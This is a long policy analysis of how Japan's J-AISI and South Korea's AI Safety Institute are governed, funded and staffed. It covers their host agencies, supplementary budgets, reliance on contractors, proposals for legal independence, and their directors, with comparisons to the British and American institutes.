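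J-AISI wanted about 25 of its planned 60 people to come on loan from ministries, and the Cabinet Office expected such loans to last one or two years. Officials who will soon return to a ministry may hesitate to annoy it. Murakami, who has risen to group chief data officer at Sompo, does not depend on a ministry for her career, but her employer has its own interest in how Japan treats AI.

J-AISI's independence in setting its research agenda is harder to judge. J-AISI says it sets its scope flexibly in light of events abroad, and Murakami's committee has a real role in choosing projects. But under the April plan, the government also expects J-AISI to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A thorough test that delayed a popular product would serve safety but could conflict with that aim.

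J-AISI's agreement with the American developer Anthropic illustrates the mixture. The two signed a memorandum on 29 October 2025 to share information about testing models and develop testing tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi the same day, with Murakami present. Takaichi thanked him for cooperating with J-AISI and said she hoped for more investment in Japan, including a development centre. Nothing suggests that this affected any test, but a fully independent tester would try to keep discussions about testing separate from those about investment.

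Korea AISI has the same tension. When the institute opened, Kim said it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean AI companies avoid obstacles abroad. MSIT's minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in November 2026 that the ministry was working to obtain world-class AI quickly using Korean models and chips. The institute may therefore have to test models that its ministry wants to succeed.

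J-AISI's publication record is better than its other grades suggest. It issues guides and software under its own name, and its status report includes frank criticism of its own governance. Two ministries still issue the main AI guidelines for companies, and J-AISI helps run the group that revises them.

J-AISI's freedom to publish may shrink as its work becomes more sensitive. The Cabinet Office wants it to collect information about AI incidents and share it with the security, defence and economy ministries or agencies. The Cabinet Office also wants J-AISI to give technical information about high-risk products to "parties concerned", and to use Japan's security clearance system to protect information. Some of this secrecy would be justified, since publishing a working attack method could help attackers. But it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether J-AISI had found nothing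 or was unable to disclose what it had found.

Some unfavourable test results have become public in South Korea. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October 2026, the lawmaker Kim Woo-young cited tests by the institute in which defences mostly failed against three kinds of attack, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*. It is unclear whether the institute published these results on its own initiative. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, also speaks to the press about policy. In an interview before the institute's second anniversary, he argued that people need somewhere to discuss new worries about AI, according to 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. But his freedom to give interviews is weaker evidence of independence than a right to publish test results would be.

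### The proposal to separate Korea AISI from ETRI

On 28 September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, called for the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, with its own budget and personnel powers. Figures he had obtained from MSIT and the institute showed that only six people there did technical evaluations of AI models. He argued that the institute's place inside ETRI made it hard to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently, according to 김.

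Lee's two complaints need different remedies. If the main problem is recruitment, the government could give the institute more posts and more flexible pay without making it a separate body. Britain's institute has about 200 people within its ministry, which supports Lee's case for more resources but gives little support to his claim that legal independence is necessary.

Independent evaluation is a better reason to separate the institute from ETRI. ETRI develops AI technology, so a tester inside it may have to judge work by colleagues or by companies that license ETRI's patents. A separate institute would avoid this problem but would still depend on MSIT unless the amendment also changed who appoints its director and approves its budget. MSIT has a larger stake in the success of Korean AI than ETRI does. Lee's proposal, as reported, does not address this dependence on MSIT.

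There are practical reasons to stay in ETRI. A separate institute would lose ETRI's AI researchers as colleagues. It would also need its own accountants, lawyers and personnel officers, a heavy burden for a body with so few testers. In Japan, the Cabinet Office wanted three of thirteen officials on loan to J-AISI to handle general management, including accounts, contracts and personnel, even though J-AISI already had a host. Creating a new organisation could also distract the institute for months while models continue to improve.

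The institute's director spoke to ZDNet Korea for its report on Lee's proposal, but he takes no position on the proposal in the quoted remarks. He said that Britain was ahead in evaluation and that South Korea was strengthening its own abilities to catch up. He also described the safety institutes as objective national bodies whose evaluations would matter more as governments decide whether to control a model. This is a good reason to make the institutes' independence visible, though he may not have meant it that way.

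Lee raised staffing again at an audit on 20 October. 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야* includes MSIT's answers on computer security and research funding but no reply about the institute. Neither it nor the ZDNet report quotes ETRI's management on separation.

In a September statement, Lee called for an amendment but did not mention a bill. Between 22 June and 3 August, lawmakers had introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills described there deal with high-risk models, AI agents, training data, labels on AI-generated material and the protection of workers and children, and none would change the institute's legal status.

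Two government processes could take up the idea. MSIT formed a study group of more than forty experts to prepare improvements to the Act in the second half of 2026, according to *'AI 기본법 제도개선 연구반' 출범···하반기 개선안 마련* (Kyunghyang Shinmun, 2026). On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, as reported in *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (OhmyNews, 2026).

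The committee's decision favours the method Lee proposed, but it makes an exception for defence and national security, which are outside the Act and should get their own legislation. Lee presented his amendment as a way to build a system for AI security. If officials treat the institute's most sensitive tests as national security work, they may want a separate law for at least part of its mission.

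### Proposals to change J-AISI's position

The Japanese proposals would keep J-AISI in IPA. In December 2025, the ruling party's panel asked for independent hiring, joint Cabinet Office responsibility, higher and more flexible pay than civil servants receive, and steady grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. It did not ask for J-AISI to become a separate legal body or move to another host.

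Sharing responsibility would connect Japan's two lines of authority. The Cabinet Office, which already leads the council that sets J-AISI's policy, would also help fund the work, so it could no longer give J-AISI a new task and leave METI to find the money. But J-AISI would have another formal supervisor, when its main organisational complaint is that it already has too many layers.

The hiring proposal would do more for J-AISI's independence, because it would let Murakami or a successor choose specialists while relying less on staff loaned by ministries and on IPA's pay scale. But neither proposal would protect J-AISI's right to publish a finding that a ministry disliked. The panel wanted foreign developers to commission J-AISI to test models before release, and those developers may care more about its skill and discretion than about its freedom from ministers.

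In April the Cabinet Office said the government needed to study shared responsibility and stable funding by the end of spring. It noted that shared responsibility would require a change in the law, which probably means amending the provisions on who supervises IPA. On 1 July, J-AISI still described its secretariat as part of IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency.

J-AISI has reorganised its secretariat. It had six teams in March 2026, but its July slides show three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. In January it said it was reviewing its structure to carry out the new budget and respond to the party panel. This change took a few months and needed no new law, whereas giving the Cabinet Office a formal share of responsibility would need parliament's approval.

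## How money reaches the institutes

Japan gave J-AISI ¥380 million in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A year later it set aside ¥8.8 billion for J-AISI and related research at AIST, an industrial research institute that partners with J-AISI. Korea AISI had 8.9 billion won for 2026, a little under ¥1 billion. Japan is now spending far more, but nearly all the money linked to J-AISI in its budget papers comes from supplementary budgets, so the government is not obliged to repeat it. Much of the money also goes to outside contractors.

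### From Japan's treasury to a test

J-AISI's project money comes through BRIDGE, a Japanese Cabinet Office programme for turning research into products and services. Ministries propose projects, and a governing board decides how much each one gets. On 22 January 2026 the board divided ¥30.21 billion from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget among five AI projects, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和7年度補正予算措置分 研究開発とSociety 5.0との橋渡しプログラム（BRIDGE）の実施方針* (2026). Two of the five projects involve J-AISI.

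According to METI's January 2026 plan for strengthening J-AISI, the Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, which pays it to IPA as an operating grant. IPA then signs contracts with private firms on J-AISI's behalf. The money goes through METI because the Cabinet Office has no authority over IPA and METI already pays IPA a grant every year.

The board made its decision about two months after the cabinet adopted the economic package behind the supplementary budget. IPA already had the accounts and purchasing office to handle the money, which is one of the clearer benefits of having a host.

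METI attached a list of products and a timetable ending in March 2027 to J-AISI's operating grant. Operating grants usually leave an agency some freedom to move money between salaries, equipment and services, but these conditions give J-AISI less room to change course.

Under METI's plan, some of this money goes towards benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. A contractor writes two similar sets of questions and answers, one for developers to train their models on and one for testing. A contractor also writes a program to check that the evaluation works. The planned subjects include bias, false information, information leaks, medicine, law, robotics and jailbreaks, which are attempts to use prompts to get around a model's safeguards. J-AISI then publishes the results, with a target of three datasets and one evaluation program.

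This design should help developers find and fix weaknesses. It may also make a good score easier to get, because the practice questions closely resemble the test.

METI also wants one guide and one testing tool for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Contractors will study how agent technology is developing, build the tool, and survey ways of certifying AI products as safe.

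So the money pays for a test that companies can run on their own products, but not necessarily for J-AISI to test anyone's model. 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office) lists four uses for the ¥8.8 billion: methods for checking Japanese-language output, guidelines and tools for AI agents, AIST's research on robots, and a study of how to evaluate frontier models before release. The fourth is still only a study, but it includes preparations for a dedicated test facility and is the closest of the four to what Britain's institute does.

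The money also has an economic purpose. In the government's list of measures, METI says the aim of strengthening J-AISI is to help companies use and develop AI, and so raise private investment in it. This aim is natural in an economic package, but it adds to the pressure on J-AISI to promote AI as well as test it.

The previous year's money followed the same route but paid for different work. METI's plan, submitted to Japan's Cabinet Office in January 2025, proposed a public call to choose firms that would survey AI safety work at home and abroad, run working groups, and help with international strategy and coordination. The firms would also look for evaluation methods that several fields could share, drawing on other BRIDGE projects in medicine, infrastructure and disaster relief. The plan had no target for a dataset or an evaluation program. J-AISI was mostly spending money to learn about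 tests, which was reasonable for an institute less than a year old but did little to prepare it to run tests itself.

### The part that goes to AIST

Only part of the ¥8.8 billion goes to IPA. In a companion plan for Japan's Cabinet Office, METI splits the robotics money between IPA and another agency. IPA's grant funds J-AISI's working groups, where companies try out safety checks on real products, including a robot that takes orders in a café and brings them to the table, and a small remotely operated vehicle that drives itself on public roads.

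The other grant goes directly from METI to AIST, which shares the work with universities and companies. AIST is to study robots that work beside people or help in daily life, and to test its methods on four products or services by March 2027. It will pass its reports to J-AISI and use the results to argue for international standards.

METI's diagram shows that J-AISI is not the customer for this research, although the Cabinet Office's description of it as contracted out to AIST could suggest that it is. J-AISI should benefit from the reports, but it does not hold the money and probably cannot redirect it if a new model raises a more urgent problem. J-AISI's part of the ¥8.8 billion is smaller than the total by an unknown amount, because the published plans do not give AIST's share.

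### Japan's initial and supplementary budgets

The main budget lists do not show the ¥8.8 billion separately. METI's entries include both J-AISI projects in a ¥34.1 billion line, nearly four times that amount, which also covers AI for regional banks, shipbuilding robots and safety tests for self-driving cars. Shipbuilding alone received ¥15 billion, according to *BRIDGE 国土交通省 新規施策一覧*, a list from the transport ministry (MLIT).

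A one-page summary of AI spending by the Cabinet Office, METI and other ministries allows a rough check of the smaller figure, ¥8.8 billion. It lists ¥24 billion in the supplementary budget for making AI trustworthy, and subtracting all the other ministries' lines under that heading leaves about ¥8.8 billion. The match could be luck, because some of those lines are parts of larger sums, but it supports reading the ¥8.8 billion as the total for both J-AISI projects, including AIST's share.

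Initial budgets have been much smaller. The initial budget for fiscal 2025 included ¥600 million for AI safety as a whole, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, which named J-AISI as the central institution. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested ¥680 million for J-AISI and related bodies to help make AI agents secure, in a list that also includes requests by METI and other ministries.

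The initial budget does not seem to include the ¥680 million requested. *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists ¥1.1 billion under the heading for trustworthy AI. About ¥800 million of this was for the education ministry's research on generative models and about ¥100 million for investigations under the AI law, which leaves only around ¥200 million for everything else.

The government probably moved the work into the supplementary budget instead. METI's January plan covers the same subject, the security of AI agents, and METI described it as bringing J-AISI's expansion forward. The education ministry's research also got most of its money from the supplementary budget. The ministry requested ¥2.79 billion in the initial budget and received about ¥800 million, then received ¥4.69 billion in the supplementary one.

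About 96 percent of Japan's money for trustworthy AI in the fiscal 2025 supplementary and fiscal 2026 initial budgets came from the supplementary budget, compared with 47 percent for all AI spending. The regular budget therefore covered much of Japan's overall AI spending, including ¥387.3 billion for METI to develop models for robots and other physical machines, but very little of its spending on safety.

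These totals leave out programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate from other spending. IPA may also pay some of J-AISI's salaries and office costs from its ordinary grant. J-AISI's regular income could therefore be larger than the amounts under the AI headings, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

### From South Korea's treasury to a test

After South Korea's National Assembly passes the budget, money for Korea AISI goes from MSIT to ETRI, where it may pay for testers' salaries or server rental. This route is shorter than Japan's, and the money can fund the institute's own staff to run models, work that J-AISI's plans mostly leave for later.

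ETRI, like other government-funded institutes in South Korea, receives two main kinds of public money. The state contributes to the institute's own programme, and ministries fund particular projects, which institutes often have to compete for. Under the project-based system, introduced in 1996, part of a researcher's pay comes from project budgets, so a team that loses a project may have to find another to cover its salaries.

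Project funding can make a laboratory responsive to ministries' needs. It also requires researchers to spend time on proposals and encourages them to choose subjects that already have a budget. Kim Myung-joo's early choice of deepfakes, which already had a budget, fits this pattern but does not prove that project funding was the cause.

In 2025 the Korean government announced that it would phase out the project-based system and move money into the contributions that institutes receive directly. This could give a group that tests AI models steadier salaries and more time for problems that take several years. It would also give ETRI's management more influence over how to divide the money. Korea AISI might then spend less effort winning projects from ministries and more competing with ETRI's chip and telecommunications laboratories for a share of the budget.

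The reform's effect depends on how the institute gets its money now. The 8.9 billion won total comes from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker who wants to separate the institute from ETRI, and is not broken down into contribution and project money. If most of it is already a fixed contribution, the reform may change little.

Kim said in October 2025 that he would use "sharply increased funding in 2026" to expand testing and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). The institute's 2025 budget must therefore have been well below 8.9 billion won.

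South Korea's plans for 2027 are larger still, but they are not mainly about safety. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reported on 1 September that the government had proposed raising its funding for AI projects by 67 percent, with MSIT giving priority to Korean foundation models and their uses. MSIT's whole budget would be 29.6 trillion won, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026). If the institute's funding stayed at its 2026 level, it would be about 0.03 percent of that budget. AI spending could easily rise without the institute receiving more.

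### The institutes' budgets by year

Korean budget years follow the calendar year, unlike Japanese ones. A figure marked "part of" covers a whole budget heading that does not list J-AISI's share separately, so it is the most J-AISI could have received under that heading.

| Institute and year | Kind of money | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, fiscal 2024 | Supplementary | ¥380 million | 内閣府, April 2026 |
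| J-AISI, fiscal 2025 | Initial | Part of ¥600 million | Japan's Cabinet Office, fiscal 2025 budget |
| J-AISI, fiscal 2025 | Supplementary | ¥8.8 billion, including AIST's research | 内閣府, April 2026 |
| J-AISI, fiscal 2026 | Request for initial budget | ¥680 million, with related bodies | METI and other ministries, fiscal 2026 request |
| J-AISI, fiscal 2026 | Initial | Part of ¥1.1 billion | Japan's Cabinet Office, fiscal 2026 budget |
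| J-AISI, fiscal 2027 | Request | Not identified | None |
| Korea AISI, 2025 | Annual budget | Not identified, but well below 2026 | Yoo, October 2025 |
| Korea AISI, 2026 | Annual budget, no split given | 8.9 billion won | 김, September 2026 |
| Korea AISI, 2027 | Government proposal | Not identified; 29.6 trillion won for all of MSIT | Money Today, September 2026 |

### Lee's figure for Japan

김 reported that, according to Lee's office, Japan had used a supplementary budget to raise its spending in this area to more than 80 billion won. This is almost certainly the ¥8.8 billion, because the two sums match at about 9.1 won to the yen and no other J-AISI figure in the Japanese papers comes close.

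Japan's figure is accurate but not directly comparable with South Korea's 8.9 billion won, which is one institute's budget for one year. Japan's includes research at AIST and pays for work scheduled over fifteen months, from January 2026 to March 2027. If J-AISI and AIST spent it evenly over that period, they would spend about ¥7 billion, or 64 billion won, a year. That is about seven times South Korea's budget, rather than the nine times suggested by comparing the totals, and it still includes AIST's share.

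The comparison depends even more on the year chosen. Japan's fiscal 2024 supplementary money was only about 3.5 billion won at the same exchange rate, less than half of Korea AISI's 2026 budget. Lee is right that Japan has moved ahead, but it did so through a single large payment. It would take at least one more budget to show that Japan intends to keep spending at that level.

### Britain and the United States

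The Cabinet Office and Lee's office each compared their own country with Britain and the United States while arguing for a stronger institute. In the table below, the Cabinet Office's conversions imply rates of ¥200 to the pound and ¥150 to the dollar. The last column converts Lee's figures at 9.1 won to the yen, the rate at which his figure for Japan matches the one in the Japanese papers.

| Institute | Cabinet Office's figure | Lee's figure | Lee's figure in yen |
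|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million initially, about ¥20 billion | 121.6 billion won | About ¥13.4 billion |
| United States | $10 million in fiscal 2024, about ¥1.5 billion | 23.2 billion won | About ¥2.5 billion |
| Japan | ¥380 million, fiscal 2024 supplementary | Over 80 billion won | At least ¥8.8 billion |
| South Korea | None | 8.9 billion won | About ¥980 million |

The figures for Britain differ partly because the Cabinet Office used the institute's initial budget, which may not be an annual sum. The American figures may come from different years. Small differences in the last column mean little because exchange rates change.

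The Cabinet Office's comparison understated Japan's funding. It set the ¥380 million beside Britain's ¥20 billion, which is more than fifty times as much, although the same document gives Japan's new figure of ¥8.8 billion a few slides later. With the newer figure, Britain's budget is a little over twice Japan's, and Japan's is nearly six times the American budget for fiscal 2024. But J-AISI has to share its money with AIST and build tests before it can run them, while the American institute can draw on NIST's experience in measurement, so the larger budget does not mean that J-AISI can do six times as much testing.

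Lee's office says Britain's institute has priority access to £1.5 billion of national computing resources in addition to its budget. South Korea's disadvantage is therefore larger than the fourteen-to-one difference in Lee's budget figures.

### Supplementary money and permanent staff

Supplementary money let Japan increase J-AISI's funding 23-fold in a year. An initial budget would have been slower, because ministries submit requests months before the fiscal year begins and the finance ministry often cuts them. Being able to add money mid-year is an advantage because the field changes so quickly.

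The money is less useful for hiring, because permanent employees will need salaries after March 2027, when METI's timetable for it ends. J-AISI can pay researchers on fixed terms, borrow officials or hire contractors, but it cannot safely offer permanent jobs on money that may not be renewed. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has J-AISI growing to 100 people by fiscal 2028, well after the current projects are due to finish. The prime minister set her higher target after the cabinet had adopted the economic package, so the package could not have reflected it.

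The ruling party panel's request for steady operating grants addresses this problem. J-AISI already receives its money as an operating grant, but the grant is paid once for a set of BRIDGE projects, which gives J-AISI little more security than a contract would. A grant that METI renewed each year as part of IPA's ordinary income could support permanent posts.

The increase also puts pressure on IPA. The ¥8.8 billion equals almost two-fifths of everything IPA received in fiscal 2023, although AIST takes part of it. IPA has to turn its share into contracts under its slow purchasing rules. When the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend officials to J-AISI, the first reason it gave was that J-AISI needed staff to carry out this budget.

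South Korea's institute, by contrast, has a 2026 budget of only about 1 percent of the research budget ETRI reported at the end of 2023. ETRI should have little difficulty administering that amount, but ETRI and its ministry could easily overlook such a small unit when they set their priorities.

Annual renewal makes its position even less certain. For the 2027 budget, 166 outside experts reviewed research projects from 32 ministries and agencies, checking whether each was necessary, too expensive or a duplicate of another, according to Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Overhaul Begins*. The government also introduced an AI system to find overlapping projects. Such a review can prevent waste, but two teams testing the same model may look like duplication when one is checking the other's results.

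### Contractors and in-house skill

Outsourcing partly solves J-AISI's hiring problem. A firm that already has engineers can start on a tool as soon as it has a contract, and J-AISI does not need to find the engineers other work when the project ends. According to Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), for example, NEC and other companies built software that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful answers, and J-AISI published it under its own name. J-AISI probably got the tool sooner than if its own staff had built it.

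The people who build a test learn things that rarely reach the final report. They know which questions models answer badly for reasons unrelated to safety, where the scoring program makes mistakes, and which attacks they tried and abandoned. If they work for a contractor, J-AISI loses much of that knowledge when the contract ends. It may then have to pay again to update the test for a new kind of model, and it will find it harder to judge how well the contractor has done the work.

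Contractors may also sell the kind of AI systems that the test will score. J-AISI can reduce this risk by publishing the methods and asking its research partners to check them, but it needs its own skilled staff to notice subtle weaknesses.

J-AISI could build skill through contracts if its own researchers worked alongside the firms, kept the code and ran the first evaluations themselves. METI's plan allows this, since it makes J-AISI responsible for the benchmarks as a whole. But the plan's targets count guides, tools and datasets, and none requires J-AISI to be able to maintain a test without the contractor. IPA and METI could therefore meet every target by March 2027 and still have to hire outside firms for the next round.

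## Who works there, and on what terms

J-AISI had 31 people at its last official count, in April 2026, and about a third of them also worked elsewhere. The Japanese government promised in December 2025 to double J-AISI's staff immediately, but no later count shows an increase. Korea AISI had only six people testing AI models in September 2026. Both institutes started quickly by taking people from their host agencies and borrowing others, but neither has yet built a large group of experienced testers.

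### The Japanese staff and the plan to double it

J-AISI had 35 people, 20 of them full-time, according to its recruitment guide of 26 December 2025. The guide dates this count to December 2026, which is almost certainly a misprint, because by July 2026 J-AISI had replaced the teams the guide describes. In February, Hiramoto told Mynavi News that about 20 people worked full-time and about 10 held concurrent posts. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted 31 people in April, including people who also had posts at IPA or RIKEN.

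These totals probably differ because of how J-AISI counted part-time specialists. Some full-time workers are also not permanent, because they are on loan from companies or ministries. None of the counts separates permanent employees, fixed-term recruits and people on loan, so J-AISI could have well below 20 permanent staff.

The totals also overstate how much work J-AISI can do. If each of the ten people in concurrent posts worked two days a week for J-AISI, together they would equal four full-time workers.

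The government first promised to double the staff in a draft of the AI Basic Plan, which it put before a ruling-party meeting on 10 December 2025, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December, Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people. The Cabinet Office later scheduled 60 for fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but the target of 200 still has no date.

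To help J-AISI reach 60 people, the Cabinet Office wanted ministries to lend it 13 officials between April and July, though in its April plan the office described that number as still under negotiation. The loans would bring J-AISI from 31 people to 44 if nobody left. J-AISI would have to hire the other 16 or borrow them from companies and research bodies.

J-AISI was already inviting applications for all seven of its teams in its December guide, and the Cabinet Office wrote in April that J-AISI was hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers. Neither document shows how many people it hired.

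The latest figure, from September, is also inconclusive. According to 김, Lee Jeong-heon's office in South Korea put Japan's staff at 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 and 200 in the long run. The Cabinet Office's April plan also gave 31, so Lee's office may have reused that number, and J-AISI could have grown over the summer.

Under the Cabinet Office's schedule, J-AISI has until the end of March 2027 to reach 60 staff. By November 2026, most of a year after the increase was meant to happen "immediately", it had reorganised its secretariat and added to its leadership, but no official count had exceeded the 35 of December 2025.

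### The Korean staff

Korea AISI planned to open with ten people from ETRI and an unspecified number on loan from other institutions. According to Asia Economy, it then planned to recruit about 20 more from 2025. That would bring its ETRI staff to about 30, close to J-AISI's total.

It is unclear how much of this recruitment took place. The figures Lee obtained cover only the evaluation office, which had seven people in September 2026. One handled law and norms, and the other six tested models to see, for example, whether they could help an attacker break into a computer or give out dangerous biological information. The institute's policy and technology divisions had their own staff.

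| Date | Institute | Total | What is known about the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Korea AISI | At least 10 planned | 10 from ETRI, plus people on loan |
| December 2025 | J-AISI | 35 | 20 full-time, 15 others |
| February 2026 | J-AISI | About 30 | About 20 full-time, 10 in concurrent posts |
| April 2026 | J-AISI | 31 | Includes concurrent posts from IPA and RIKEN |
| September 2026 | Korea AISI | Not given | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them testers |

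A shortage of trained people may be one reason for the small number of testers. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the Korean company ThinkforBL, told 김 that South Korea had programmes to train AI developers, chip engineers and security staff but none for specialists in AI trustworthiness. His company runs such training, so it would benefit from more of it. Still, an institute that needs people who understand both models and attacks has few candidates in any country.

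### Comparison with Britain and the United States

The Cabinet Office reported that the British institute had more than 200 staff, including 90 specialists, and a target of 300. Lee's office also reported about 200 staff, of whom more than 100 were technical, according to the institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, gives a figure of only about 100 employees, which may cover just the technical staff.

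The American centre is much closer in size to J-AISI. The Cabinet Office put its staff at about 30 in 2024, and Lee's office put it at 34. Both gave a target of 80. Those counts may now be too high, because Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that people had left. The centre also had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was running it alongside their main job.

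김's headline exaggerates the gap by comparing South Korea's six testers with the whole staff of the American and Japanese institutes. Britain's technical staff are a better comparison, and they outnumbered the Korean testers by more than 16 to one. South Korea may even have been ahead of Japan in testing, since, according to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI could not yet carry out evaluations itself in April.

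### Terms of employment at IPA

People who join J-AISI's secretariat become IPA employees. J-AISI tells applicants that the work is much like work at a private company, except that purchasing and paperwork are very different because a public body has to be transparent and fair. Staff normally work in the office but can work from home if their circumstances or duties call for it.

A company that lends an employee to J-AISI signs a contract with IPA. The employee keeps their job at the company, and IPA pays the company a salary set by IPA's rules. If the company's own salary is higher, it presumably covers the difference. J-AISI can therefore get an engineer IPA could not afford to hire, provided the employer is willing to subsidise the salary.

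Full-time secondment is the standard arrangement at J-AISI. Highly specialised people can come for two or three days a week instead, and J-AISI also appoints expert members whom it pays by the hour. Others take part in its working groups without pay. These arrangements give J-AISI access to more expertise than you would expect from its headcount, though it cannot rely on volunteers to drop their own work when a new model needs urgent testing.

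J-AISI accepts people who have a second job. Its guide applies the same conflict-of-interest rules to side jobs, concurrent posts and secondments. The outside employer cannot bid for contracts on work that the person handles, but it can bid for J-AISI's other contracts. The guide gives no salary scale or contract length, so applicants can't tell from it whether a job is permanent.

A job notice from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), one of J-AISI's partner bodies, gives a rough idea of public pay in the field. NICT offered ¥515,000 to ¥534,000 a month, or about ¥6.2 million to ¥6.4 million a year before any bonus, for a researcher to study attacks on AI systems. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent ability and a record of good papers. The contract ran to the end of March 2027, and NICT could renew it for up to five years in total.

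NICT sets its own pay, so IPA may offer more or less than NICT does. But NICT ties its salaries to those of civil servants, and IPA also has to justify its pay against civil service salaries, so neither can easily raise an offer when a private company wants the same researcher.

Pay may not be the only obstacle to hiring. J-AISI asks everyone it hires for a working knowledge of AI and security, the ability to write guidelines and teaching materials, and a score of at least 730 out of 990 on the TOEIC English test. These are sensible demands for an office that publishes guidance and works with foreign institutes, but they could exclude a gifted tester who writes poorly or has little English, unless J-AISI makes exceptions.

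### Terms of employment at ETRI

ETRI had more freedom over pay by the time it was looking for a director. According to Asia Economy, a June 2024 decision to let state research institutes spend royalties on staff effectively removed the cap on researchers' salaries, so ETRI could pay someone more than its president earned.

Bang, the president, hoped this would help him recruit a leading scholar as director, such as Ha Jung-woo of Naver. Private-sector pay was an obstacle. Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses, twice the salary of the head of the Institute for Basic Science, who was one of the best-paid leaders of a state research institute. Bang thought the post's national importance would also attract top people.

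ETRI's royalty income is an advantage of having it as host. The royalties averaged almost 34 billion won a year over the previous three years, nearly four times the safety institute's 2026 budget. A new institute would have had no patents to license. However, the money belongs to ETRI, and the safety institute would have to persuade ETRI's management to spend some of it on testers.

ETRI eventually appointed a university professor instead of Ha. The professor's salary is not public, and there is no record of ETRI using royalties to pay the institute's staff. Higher pay would help only if there were posts to fill, so too few posts, low pay or both could explain why the institute has only six testers.

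The research council that oversees ETRI planned further changes for 2026. Its chairman, Kim Young-sik, told the ministry in January that the council would abolish blind hiring from March, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI연구소 6월 대전 개소…'AI 연구동료' 시범운영*. Under blind hiring, recruiters do not see details such as where an applicant studied. This is meant to prevent favouritism, but it can make researchers harder to judge by their past work and colleagues. The council also wanted to use special recruitment more widely and to introduce bonuses for outstanding researchers and teams from July.

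These changes would give ETRI more ways to attract a model tester, but they would also help other state institutes compete for the same person. The council was preparing to open a national AI research institute in Daejeon with a budget of 40 billion won for the year, more than four times that of Korea AISI. A young researcher interested in using AI for science might well prefer to work there.

Unlike borrowed staff, ETRI's permanent researchers can stay with a subject for many years. It is less clear how long new recruits at the safety institute can expect to stay, or whether ETRI lets them hold a second job. The published plan gives only how many the institute intends to hire.

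### The two directors

Akiko Murakami has directed J-AISI since it opened, while working as an executive in the Sompo insurance group. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and moved to its software development laboratory in 2016. In 2021 she went to Sompo Japan to lead its digital work. Slides from AISI Japan (July 2026) list her as chief data officer of Sompo Japan since 2024 and group chief data officer of its parent company since 2025.

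Murakami holds three senior posts, and she took on the largest of her company roles after J-AISI opened. Her experience is useful to an institute that advises companies, since she has developed AI and now manages its use in a large business. But she cannot give J-AISI her full attention, even though it is supposed to double in size. She depends heavily on her deputies to hire people, settle disputes between ministries and respond to day-to-day problems.

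Kim Myung-joo, the first director of Korea's institute, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, with a background in computer engineering, when the science ministry announced his appointment on 12 November 2024. He had also led a research centre on trustworthy AI and an international association for AI ethics, and had served as an expert in the OECD-linked Global Partnership on AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024) gives his term as three years, ending on 11 November 2027.

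A fixed term gives Kim some security and lets him plan beyond one budget. It also gives the ministry a regular chance to replace him. When 김 interviewed him in November 2026, he had a year left as director. The first search took about five months, so an equally long search for his successor would need to begin around the middle of 2027.

Neither director had published work on testing frontier models before taking the job, which was normal in 2024, when few people outside the AI companies had tested them. Murakami knows industrial AI and Kim knows ethics and security, so they are well suited to representing an institute and setting its aims. But both need deputies and senior staff who can judge whether a model evaluation is any good.

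### J-AISI's leadership and groups in July 2026

By July 2026, J-AISI had three deputy directors under Murakami, named in its slides as Hiramoto, Nishimura (西村卓) and Sekine (関根聡). The slides also list Asaoka (浅岡孝充) as strategic governance investigator, a title that suggests policy work more than testing. Neither Sekine nor Asaoka appeared among the executives in the December recruitment guide.

The most important change is that Nishimura is now secretary-general as well as deputy director, while Hiramoto is deputy director only. This is easy to miss because the slides print each title above the name it belongs to. Hiramoto still held both titles in February, when he was also running IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center. Nishimura came from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and later worked at Japan's consulate in Sydney and on medical data at the Cabinet Office. In December,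 J-AISI described him as working for it full-time.

If that is still true, J-AISI's daily management has passed from Hiramoto, who split his time with IPA, to someone who does not. The change is sensible for an office that has to recruit dozens of people. It may also slightly weaken J-AISI's connection to IPA, since Hiramoto could settle many questions between the two because he held both jobs.

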